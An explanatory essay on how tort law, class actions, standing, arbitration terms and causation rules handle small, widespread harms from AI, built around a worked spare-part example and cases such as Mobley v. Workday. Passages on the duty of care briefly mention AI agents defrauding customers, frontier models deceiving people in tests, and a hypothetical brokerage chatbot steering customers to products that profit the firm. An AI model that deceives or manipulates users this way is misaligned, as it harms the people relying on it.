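# Small, widespread harms from AI: what lawsuits can achieve and what could replace them

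## What diffuse AI harms are and how liability is meant to prevent them

A diffuse harm is small for each person affected but large in total. Artificial intelligence (AI) is prone to causing such harms because one system can serve a very large number of people. Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* that a negligent doctor harms one patient at a time, whereas a negligently designed algorithm could affect thousands. Two kinds of company may be responsible: the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users in a product or service, though one company is often both.

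The usual legal remedy for harm is a lawsuit in which the injured person seeks damages from whoever is responsible. The prospect of paying is also supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Diffuse harms weaken both compensation and deterrence, because each victim has little to gain from suing and often nobody can identify the victims.

### Screening, advice and training data

Workday sells recruitment software to employers. One feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group.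 Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The judge called that a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

Nobody has proved the alleged bias. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments that employers decide whom to reject and that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that the AI scored them. Workday also says the applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is due in March 2027. Still, they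 show why the harm is hard to identify. Losing out on a job is serious, but a biased score would lower many people's chances only a little, and a rejection it caused would look like any other.

Wrong advice is a more everyday case. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports a September 2025 test in which the British consumer organisation asked six AI tools 40 common questions. ChatGPT told the testers that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen states, which is untrue for British residents travelling without a visa. Asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure, although the allowance for this tax-free savings account was £20,000. The tools' overall scores ranged from 55 to 71 out of 100. Which? later tested five free chatbots on 15 personal finance questions, and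 the best scored 67% for accuracy. Google replied that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own runs with web search switched on gave different results.

Neither test measured how many people acted on a wrong answer or how much they lost by it, so the size of this harm is unknown. The number of people exposed is easier to establish. Which? estimated from a survey that more than 25 million British adults search the web with AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If bad answers cost one in a thousand of those users $10 in a week (both figures are made up), the total for that week would be at least $7 million.

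The data that developers train on can also expose personal information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion samples scraped from the web, and estimates that at least 136,000 of its images show résumés of people with a public online presence. Most of the résumés the researchers checked by hand gave contact details such as a phone number or home address, and a significant number included a photograph, date of birth or passport number.

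Book authors have obtained money from an AI developer. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement is a limited precedent because an earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, and that Anthropic's wrong was taking the books from pirate websites. The victims were also unusually easy to find, because there was a list of titles, which authors can search on the website of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement. By contrast, someone whose résumé ended up among billions of scraped images will probably never find out that it was used.

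### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest it is. Her running example is a facial recognition system that works worse for people of colour. If the police stop someone because of a false match, that person suffers individual harm. The people of colour subjected to the system together suffer collective harm, which in her account is the sum of the harms to the members, who may be strangers. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everybody shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Because this interest is different from the individual ones, adding up the individual injuries does not give the societal harm.

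Most diffuse harms are collective harms in this sense, and each member's share is small. A damages claim can address individual harm directly and, in principle, collective harm too, because a court can add up individual losses and order a company to pay. It cannot address societal harm, because the person suing has to show a loss of their own. Someone who never applied for a job through Workday may care whether older applicants are treated fairly, but has no lost wages to claim. Smuha mentions cases in which people used individual rights to address a societal problem, such as the Dutch *Urgenda* climate case of 2019, but notes that courts in such cases typically still require them to show individual harm. Individuals can also consent to a practice in exchange for a service, and so give up a right that would have protected other people as well.

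This limits what a claim can compensate more than what it can prevent. If the threat of paying rejected applicants led a vendor to remove a bias, people who never applied would also benefit. But the threat would be too weak, because its size depends on the applicants' losses and leaves out everyone else's interest.

Some wrongs fit the scheme badly. Wilf-Townsend discusses copyright holders whose individual works may have contributed nothing traceable to an AI company's revenue, although the works together clearly did. The individual claims are then worth nothing, and so is their sum, yet the complaint belongs to a definite group of people rather than to society at large. Wilf-Townsend calls this an aggregate wrong, one that exists only when conduct towards many people is added together.

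### The spare-part example

Real cases have disputed facts and missing numbers, so an invented one with fixed numbers is useful. Suppose an AI assistant gives repair advice and sometimes recommends a part that does not fit.

- 5 million users each waste $30 on a part that does not fit.
- 4 million of them would have bought the wrong part anyway.
- 1 million bought it because of the assistant.
- Nobody can tell which users belong to which group.
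- Testing that would have prevented the assistant's errors costs $10 million.

The users waste $150 million between them, but the assistant caused only $30 million of that (1 million times $30). Someone could work out these totals by comparing how often people buy the wrong part with and without the assistant's help, but the comparison wouldn't identify which buyers lost money because of the assistant. Any one buyer can say only that there is a one-in-five chance the assistant was to blame.

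Society as a whole would benefit if the company tested, because spending $10 million would save $30 million. But the law may not give the company a reason to test.

### What a person who sues has to prove

Tort law requires someone who wrongfully injures another to pay for the loss. The details vary by country and US state, but in an ordinary negligence case the person suing generally has to prove four things.

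The first is that the company owed them a duty of care, as a driver owes one to other people on the road. This is uncertain, because courts in many countries with English-style common law hesitate to recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial loss, as opposed to bodily injury or damaged property, and $30 wasted on a spare part is purely financial. A contract or a consumer protection statute may provide another basis for the claim. It is useful to assume that one does, since the difficulties that follow remain even then.

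The next element is breach, which means that the company fell short of reasonable care. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The company behind the assistant fails this test because the burden is $10 million and the expected loss is $30 million.

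The claimant must also prove causation. This usually means but-for causation, that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Civil courts generally require this to be more likely than not, so a one-in-five chance is far too low.

Finally, the person suing must have suffered damage, meaning a loss that the law recognises. The wasted $30 would probably count, but unease about having one's résumé in a training dataset might not.

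All this describes fault-based liability, under which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if someone got hurt. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Common-law courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and many legal systems apply a form of it to defective products, though deciding whether a design is defective can raise the question of reasonable care again. Applied to AI, strict liability would mean users did not have to find out which tests the developer ran and which it skipped. They would still have to prove causation and damage, so a buyer of the wrong part who cannot show that the assistant caused the mistake would lose under either rule.

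### Why the prospect of paying should make a company careful

The deterrence argument treats the company as a bookkeeper. It takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the payments it avoids. Write C for the cost of the precaution, H for the harm it would prevent, and q for the share of that harm that the company expects to pay for, allowing for the chance that people sue and the chance that they win. The company then takes the precaution if

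C < q × H

If q is 1, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so its interests match everyone else's. This is much of why liability appeals to people, including the current US administration, which prefers existing liability law to new rules for AI. No official has to work out which tests a developer should run, because the developer knows its own product best and has a reason to look for the cheapest way to avoid harm.

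In the spare-part example, the company tests if q is above one third. If it expects to pay for all the harm, spending $10 million on testing saves it $30 million in payments. But if only one in ten of the people harmed would recover their $30, expected payments fall to $3 million. A company that cares only about money then skips the testing and saves $7 million, while its users suffer $30 million of harm. **The argument fails when expected payments fall so far below the harm that the precaution costs more than the payments it would avoid.** If testing cost $1 million, it would still save the company money at one in ten.

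Payments can also be too high. If all 5 million buyers collected $30, the company would owe $150 million. It would then have reason to spend $100 million to prevent $30 million of harm, or to withdraw an assistant that was useful on the whole.

Fault-based and strict liability differ in who bears the harm that proper testing fails to prevent. Suppose the testing caught only two thirds of the errors, leaving $10 million of harm. Under a fault rule, a company that had tested properly would owe nothing, and its users would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the company would still owe the $10 million. Either rule gives the company a reason to test, provided that people can collect. Strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether to recommend spare parts at all.

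Deterrence does not depend on who receives the money. A company has as much reason to avoid a payment to the state as an equal payment to the people it misled. Compensating those people is a separate aim, and a rule can achieve one aim without the other.

The bookkeeper picture is incomplete. Managers may misjudge the risk of a lawsuit, and a company without assets has little to lose from one. A company may also test its product for fear of losing customers, but that pressure is weak for diffuse harms because users who do not realise that the assistant caused the harm have no reason to leave.

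### What pushes expected payments down

Small individual losses can stop a case before it begins, because hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $30. Smuha calls this the threshold problem, where the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of challenging it, even when the total harm is significant. Class actions, in which a few named people sue for everyone in a defined group, exist partly to get around this problem.

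Causation is hard to prove even for someone willing to pay for a lawsuit, because the assistant's bad recommendation came from a model whose behaviour depends on training data and design choices that outsiders normally cannot inspect. The user has to connect the purchase with the recommendation and then, under a fault rule, connect the recommendation with something the developer should have done differently. Many users will not even suspect a problem. Smuha uses the term "knowledge gap" for the way the opacity of AI systems makes harm hard to notice, and harder still to demonstrate and trace to its cause.

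People who object to the use of their own work or data face a different difficulty. They have to prove training-set membership, meaning that the developer used their particular text, image or record to train the model. Wilf-Townsend thinks this may be very easy if the developer kept a searchable copy of its training data or trained on a known collection. Otherwise, a writer may have only the model's outputs as evidence, and a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

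## Judging whether one person's claim is worth bringing

Before looking into what caused a loss, a lawyer can ask whether the case could ever pay and whether a court would hear it, since these questions cost less to answer. For a user in the spare-part example, a one-in-five chance of recovering $30 is worth $6 on average before any expense. Even $6 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that a court could identify the real victims and would compensate each of them in full.

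### Claims that cost more than they recover

Lawyers call a valid claim that costs more to pursue than it can recover a negative-value claim. Klerman's *Posner and Class Actions* (2019) quotes the American judge Richard Posner's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." The remark comes from a 2004 case about loans against tax refunds. According to Feldman's case brief, *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*, the plaintiffs sued on behalf of 17 million borrowers, each seeking $15 to $30.

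*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of Joe, whose airline cancels his flight and is reluctant to refund his $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost Joe $500, while the airline, which already has a lawyer on retainer, pays only $10 for each extra case. Joe has little reason to sue, so he will accept less than his claim is worth. If an AI legal adviser could file the claim for $10, Joe would be more likely to sue, although a court might penalise him if the adviser invented a precedent. The spare-part user would still not sue, because the $10 cost is more than the $6 they stand to gain.

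Ignoring a small loss is therefore rational, even before the user considers calling a lawyer. Recovering $6 is worth at most 18 minutes to a user who values their time at $20 an hour. In that time, the user would have to notice the mistake, find out that the assistant tends to make it, and file the claim.

The 5 million claims, worth $6 each, add up to $30 million, which equals the harm the assistant caused. Together they are large enough to make the company test the assistant, but no claim is worth bringing on its own. Separate lawsuits would also be wasteful. At $500 each in legal fees, a million victims would spend $500 million to recover $30 million.

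### Standing to sue in a US federal court

Even someone willing to sue must have standing to be heard in a US federal court. Standing means a personal stake in the dispute, and it requires that the person has suffered a concrete harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so thousands of law-abiding people matched. Sergio Ramirez learned he was one of them when a car dealership refused to sell him a car. A class of 8,185 people, including Ramirez, sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the jury awarded each of them almost $1,000 in statutory damages and over $6,000 in punitive damages, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies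 Circuit Split* (2021).

The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 could seek damages for TransUnion's careless procedures. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to other businesses, which the Court thought close enough to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue. The Court compared this to writing a defamatory letter and keeping it in a desk drawer. They also could not recover for the risk that TransUnion would send the alert later. A risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough, but the risk alone does not justify damages. Only Ramirez had standing on two further claims, about badly formatted mailings, because, as SCOTUSblog reported, nobody else had shown that they opened them.

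*Standing and Privacy Harms* criticises the majority for denying consumers standing even though Congress had expressly given them the right to sue. The majority reasoned that a company can break a law without injuring anyone. This limit on standing does not apply to state courts, so a claim that fails in federal court may still go ahead in state court.

The user who wasted $30 can easily show a concrete harm, since the Court readily accepts monetary loss. Someone whose résumé is in a training dataset would have a harder time. If the developer merely stores the file, the case closely resembles those of the class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose misleading credit files were not sent to third parties, and who lacked standing. If a model gave the person's phone number to strangers, the case would look more like those of the 1,853 class members whose reports were sent out, and who had standing.

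### The limited duty to prevent economic and emotional loss

A person with standing who sues for negligence must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which courts rarely recognise for purely financial loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates this limit with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. Accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender that relied on their report lost money. The lender could not recover for negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

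Courts are about as strict with emotional harm. They make exceptions for people who saw a family member killed or were in physical danger, and for a few special relationships, such as the one between a mortician and a dead person's family. A New Jersey court held in 2011 that a restaurant had no duty to protect vegetarian customers from the emotional distress they suffered after it served them meat.

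The rule on economic loss exists partly because a single careless statement can reach any number of people, and courts do not want to impose liability without a foreseeable limit. Diffuse harms raise this same concern, so the rule is least helpful to claimants when an AI system gives the same bad advice to millions.

Ramakrishnan thinks the rule produces absurd results when AI systems act on their own. If a developer carelessly released a sales agent that defrauded customers, the law would treat the developer like a stock trader whose parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market. The trader owes nothing to anyone foolish enough to trade on them. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty on developers to take care not to release AI agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. The main example is fraud for economic loss, and the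 outrageous infliction of emotional distress for emotional harm.

The best argument for this duty is that the developer created the agent and its tendency to deceive. A partial precedent is a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely economic. But the bank knew or should have known about that employee's past behaviour, and a developer may have no comparable warning. Ramakrishnan replies that the risk is foreseeable because researchers have seen frontier models deceive people in tests. A weaker argument is based on the safety commitments developers have made to governments, but Ramakrishnan concedes that a victim would struggle to show that they personally relied on them.

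Most of the case against the duty also comes from Ramakrishnan:

- **It could grow too broad.** A general duty not to cause emotional distress might let users sue because a company retired a model they loved. Some users did grieve when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. Tying the duty to conduct that would be seriously wrong in a human is meant to exclude such claims.
- **The limit on who can sue could disappear.** Traditional fraud claims require the victim's reliance to have been reasonable. If courts also protected people who trusted a chatbot unreasonably, the old worry about unlimited liability would return.
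- **It could be expensive.** A duty to prevent models from publishing private facts might place a significant burden on developers, though Ramakrishnan would still impose it.
- **Companies might look less hard for risks.** What a developer learns about its model's faults, and especially what it publishes, can help the people suing it. This is true of liability in general, and it is one reason Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before release.

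Even if courts accepted all of this, the spare-part user would probably gain nothing. A shop assistant who recommended the wrong part in good faith would have committed neither fraud nor a crime. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on consumers' clear safety expectations, which might cover some bad advice, but a $30 part that doesn't fit is hardly a safety matter.

Suing over what the company promised avoids the problem, because a claim of misleading marketing does not depend on a duty to test the product carefully. In June 2026, for example, subscribers filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic had overstated how much use its Claude Max plans allow, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. The person suing must still show that the company made a misleading claim, which is harder if the developer warned users about errors.

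### Arbitration clauses and liability waivers

Such warnings are part of the terms of service, which can also keep a claim out of court. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth and to check it before using it. They also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They give up the right to join a class action. They accept that OpenAI will owe them at most $100 or what they paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

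Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a similar cap, based on six months of payments, and exclude almost every kind of damages, including for negligence. Both companies' limits apply only as far as the law allows, which varies from place to place.

The $100 cap makes no difference to someone who lost $30. The class action waiver matters far more, because joining with others is the obvious way to make a $6 claim worth bringing. In December 2025, Microsoft accused ChatGPT subscribers of trying to avoid OpenAI's arbitration clause by bringing a class action over Microsoft's cloud computing deal with OpenAI (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*).

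Lawyers have sometimes pressured companies that require arbitration by filing thousands of individual demands at once, since the company often has to pay a fee for each. OpenAI's terms reduce that pressure. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar demands within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together for a single set of fees. A million demands could then lead to as few as 20,000 sets of fees instead of a million.

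None of this applies to people who never accepted the terms. A developer that scraped someone's résumé from the web has no contract with that person, so it has no waiver to rely on. But without a contract, the person also lacks one of the easier ways to show that the developer owed them a duty.

### Small-claims courts, fee shifting and fixed damages

Small-claims courts let people sue over modest sums without a lawyer, and OpenAI's terms allow individual claims there. This removes most of the $500 legal bill, but the user still has to pay a filing fee and spend time on the case. It also doesn't change the one-in-five chance, and it is hard to find out in a short hearing how a model came to recommend a part.

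Fee shifting changes who pays the lawyers. In the US, each side normally pays its own, but some consumer statutes make a losing company pay the consumer's lawyer too. In England, the loser generally pays for both sides in larger cases. Statutory damages change how much a person can win, because the law fixes a sum for each violation, whatever the person lost. The table shows how these rules affect a spare-part user who has a one-in-five chance of winning, if each side spends $500 on lawyers.

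| Rule | Result if the user wins | Result if the user loses | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each side pays its own lawyer | −$470 | −$500 | −$494 |
| A losing company pays the user's lawyer | $30 | −$500 | −$394 |
| The loser pays both lawyers | $30 | −$1,000 | −$794 |
| A losing company pays the user's lawyer and fixed damages of $1,000 | $1,000 | −$500 | −$200 |
| A losing company pays the user's lawyer and fixed damages of $5,000 | $5,000 | −$500 | $600 |

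Fee shifting helps people who are likely to win, and the spare-part user is unlikely to. If the loser pays for both sides, suing becomes even less attractive for that user. Fixed damages can make the claim worthwhile, but only if they are far larger than the loss. They may also improve the chance of winning, which the table leaves out. Someone who has to prove only that the company broke the rule, and not that they lost money by it, may have a much better chance than one in five. With a 90% chance of winning and the company paying the lawyer if it loses, even $100 in fixed damages would make the claim worth $40 on average.

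The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, plus lawyers' fees, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Ramirez's case. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans, allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that people can sue under it without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In federal court, they would still need to show concrete harm, which most of the TransUnion class lacked.

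Fixed sums can also add up to far more than the harm. If all 5 million spare-part users collected $1,000, the company would owe $5 billion for $30 million of harm. Illinois faced a similar problem after its supreme court held in 2023 that every scan of the same person's fingerprint was a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. The sums could also be very large in a proposed class action filed against OpenAI in May 2026. It alleges that the company let third parties collect what users typed into ChatGPT, and it seeks $5,000 per violation for a class that may include millions of people. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* notes that OpenAI's terms contain an arbitration agreement with a class action waiver.

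### Which AI harms pass these checks

Claims for severe individual injuries are often worth bringing. Large losses justify a lawyer's fees, physical injury is plainly a concrete harm, and the duty to avoid causing it is well established. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a US Senate subcommittee about her product liability suit against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, which she accuses of endangering her son's physical and mental health. Terms of service can still obstruct such claims. Futurism's *Safety Last* reported that by the time of the hearing, her case had gone to arbitration and the company was arguing that terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100.

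Cost alone makes the spare-part user's claim not worth bringing. The person whose résumé is in a training dataset may lack standing in federal court, and would need a privacy statute or something similar to sue under.

A rejected job applicant such as Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, has a stronger reason to sue than either. Lost wages can be worth suing over, and American discrimination statutes give applicants a legal basis for a claim and usually let those who win recover their lawyers' fees. The applicant still has to prove that the software caused the rejection.

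## Proving that a model caused a loss

A user who can afford to sue and gets a hearing still has to prove but-for causation. With an AI model, this means proving that a choice the developer made in training or design produced the model's behaviour, that the behaviour reached the user, and that the user would not have suffered the loss otherwise.

AI models rarely leave the kind of evidence found in a case about failed brakes, where an engineer can examine the broken part, the driver was obviously in the car, and the crash happened seconds after the brakes failed.

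### From the developer's choice to the model's behaviour

The ideal evidence would be a second model, trained identically except that the developer made the right choice. No such model exists, training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and no court will order that expense for a $30 claim. Training also involves chance, such as the order in which the model processes its data, so a retrained model would differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the developer's choice. One retrained model might give the right answer by luck, so the claimant would need several.

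Some choices are easier to test. If the developer had switched off a filter or given the assistant a badly worded standing instruction, an expert with access to the system could reverse the change and ask the question again. In the spare-part example, the developer's fault was skipping the testing, so the claimant has to show what the tests would have found and that the developer would then have fixed the problem. Internal emails may be better evidence of that than the model.

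Training-data attribution is an attempt to trace a model's output to particular training texts without retraining the model. One family of methods, influence functions, uses the finished model to estimate how the probability of an output would change if a text had counted slightly more or less in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) searched a full training collection of more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the texts that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. Its method found influential texts better than the others it was compared with, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that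 stated the fact in question. Some of the influential texts only mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, covers far more data. It searches trillions of training tokens and finds passages that match a model's output word for word within seconds. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the tool's developers warn against treating the passage as the cause of the output.

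If a faulty parts list misled the repair assistant, these methods might find it, but they would not prove but-for causation. The same mistake might appear on fifty websites, so removing any one of them would change nothing. And if the assistant is generally unreliable about spare parts, no particular text may have caused the error. Attribution by influence functions also requires the model's parameters and training data. A US court can order a developer to hand over evidence before trial, but a $30 claim won't pay for an expert to analyse it.

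People other than the developer may have made choices that affected the answer. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for damage by AI agents, even when the victims are clear, and that the developer and user both shape a model's behaviour. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider and any company that customised the model. For example, a shop might have connected the repair assistant to an outdated catalogue, or the user might have typed the wrong model number for their washing machine.

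### From the model's behaviour to the person

Someone who chatted with an assistant can often prove that it caused their loss, because many services store conversations. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts use the stored log of an interaction as the main evidence of what happened, and infer from it where the system departed from what the user had authorised.

Logs are less helpful to people who never dealt with the system directly. A rejected job applicant normally sees the rejection but not the score behind it. Someone who read an AI summary above their search results probably didn't save it, and may get a different one if they search again.

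The company can also argue that the user should have checked the answer. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court rejected that defence. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users can check them and generally know not to trust AI blindly, because it regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Under that reasoning, the repair assistant's developer would be responsible for what the assistant told people, but users would still have to show what they would have done without it.

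### What would have happened otherwise

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the third link with a hypothetical case based on a real one, *Newman v. Google*. A video platform uses a machine-learning tool to decide which uploads are suitable. Black creators sue, and a comparison of similar videos shows that the tool rejects theirs about 20% more often than other people's. The creators can prove the bias, but none of them can prove that it caused the tool to reject a particular video.

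Reviewing each video individually would be slow and expensive, which is why the platform uses a tool. The creators could instead run the videos through an unbiased tool and see which ones it accepts. But many unbiased tools are possible, and two of them might each reject 100 of the same 1,000 videos and agree on only 70. Each would then reject 30 videos that the other accepts. The creators of those videos would have a case if one tool were used but not if the other were, and there is no reason to prefer either tool. Models that perform about equally well overall can treat the same person differently, which Wilf-Townsend calls model multiplicity.

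Another problem is model inconsistency, which occurs when one model treats the same person differently on different occasions. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage whose chatbot steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. Chatbots often generate their words partly at random, and each answer affects the rest of the conversation. Customers with nearly identical finances therefore get different recommendations, and the same customer could get a different one on a second try.

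An expert can reduce the problem of inconsistent answers by asking the model the same question many times. Suppose the repair assistant names the wrong part in 300 of 1,000 runs and a properly tested version does so in only 60. If testing introduced no new errors, there is an 80% chance that a user who got the wrong answer would have avoided it with the tested version. More runs would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't help establish what the user would have bought with better advice. In the spare-part example, most users would have bought the wrong part anyway.

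*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes that AI makes causation unusually hard to prove. It attributes this view to "technological exceptionalism" and notes that human decisions are imperfect too. The basic problem is older than AI. For example, studies of a toxic chemical may show that it caused 20% of the cancers in a town without showing which ones. AI increases the number of small decisions to which this problem applies.

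Courts in chemical cases have often used a simple calculation that works equally well here. Let R be the number of losses with the wrongful conduct divided by the number without it. If the conduct only ever adds losses, the chance that it caused any one of them is

1 − 1/R

If a tool rejects 120 videos where an unbiased one would have rejected 100, R is 1.2, and each rejection has a one-in-six chance of being due to bias. In the spare-part example, R is 5 million divided by 4 million, or 1.25, which again gives a chance of one in five. The chance exceeds one half only if the conduct more than doubles the number of losses.

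The one-in-six figure is a minimum. A biased tool might also accept some videos that an unbiased one would reject, and then bias would account for more than 20 of the 120 rejections. The creators could point this out, but they couldn't say how many more because of model multiplicity.

### What the more-likely-than-not threshold does to payments

If courts apply the more-likely-than-not rule to the statistics alone, either all 5 million spare-part users win or all of them lose. The table keeps the number of users and the $30 loss fixed and varies how many of the losses the assistant caused.

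| Losses caused by the assistant | Chance for each user | Harm caused | Developer pays |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 20% | $30 million | $0 |
| 2 million | 40% | $60 million | $0 |
| 3 million | 60% | $90 million | $150 million |
| 4 million | 80% | $120 million | $150 million |

In the original example, the developer pays nothing for $30 million of harm and has no financial reason to spend $10 million on testing. With 4 million victims, it pays $150 million for $120 million of harm, because the million users who would have bought the wrong part anyway also win. **The rule never makes the developer pay the right amount in any of these rows.**

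It also creates odd incentives near the threshold. Suppose a developer's assistant caused 3 million of the 5 million losses. If the developer prevents slightly more than a million of them, the assistant accounts for just under half of those that remain, and the developer's bill falls from $150 million to nothing. The developer then has no financial reason to prevent the losses the assistant still causes, which come to almost $60 million.

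A developer's liability also depends on how many people would make the same mistake without its assistant. Suppose again that the assistant causes 1 million losses, but only 900,000 other users would have bought the wrong part anyway. The chance that the assistant caused any given user's loss is now about 53%, so all 1.9 million users win and the developer pays $57 million, even though its conduct is no worse than in the original example and it caused the same harm. The threshold therefore protects developers most where people often make mistakes on their own, which probably includes home repairs and personal finance.

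Even 80% might not be enough if the evidence is purely statistical. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a driver could not identify the bus that had forced her off course. The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The court held that favourable odds were not sufficient evidence that the bus belonged to the company.

Evidence about a particular person can raise or lower the odds that the model caused their loss. A user would have a strong claim if their chat log showed that they had picked the right part until the assistant talked them out of it, but almost no claim if they already had the wrong part in their basket. The spare-part example assumes that no such evidence exists. Under proportional damages, the developer pays for the total harm and everyone who may have been a victim shares the money. This would avoid the threshold, but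 US courts have been reluctant to adopt it.

### Making fault easier to prove

Most proposals to help people who sue AI companies concern the first link. Ramakrishnan suggests extending the malfunction doctrine from product liability law to negligence claims about AI. Under that doctrine, someone whose new car suddenly loses its brakes may not have to identify the exact defect, because sound brakes don't fail like that. Under the proposal, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

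One could object that models sometimes misbehave even when developers are careful, so misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness than a brake failure. But the jury could still decide for the developer, which can present the records of its own testing. The doctrine would help someone who lost their savings to a deceptive AI agent, but it would probably not cover the spare-part user, for the same reasons that Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care would not. Even if it did, it would establish only that the developer may have been careless, and the one-in-five chance would remain.

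Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone. The rule works well for tigers because the cause of the injury is seldom in doubt.

In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm. A business whose systems an agent had broken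 into would clearly benefit. The spare-part users are customers rather than third parties, and they would still have to prove causation, as under any form of strict liability. The draft could help with diffuse harm if a later version also made causation easier to prove.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, makes a narrower proposal in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026). Victims would not have to prove a defect, but only if a frontier model caused catastrophic harm. The proposal deliberately excludes small, widespread harms, such as millions of $30 losses.

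### Evidence and presumptions in the European Union

European lawmakers have paid more attention to how hard it is to get evidence. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees recent EU reforms as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving the harm. The main reform is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product.

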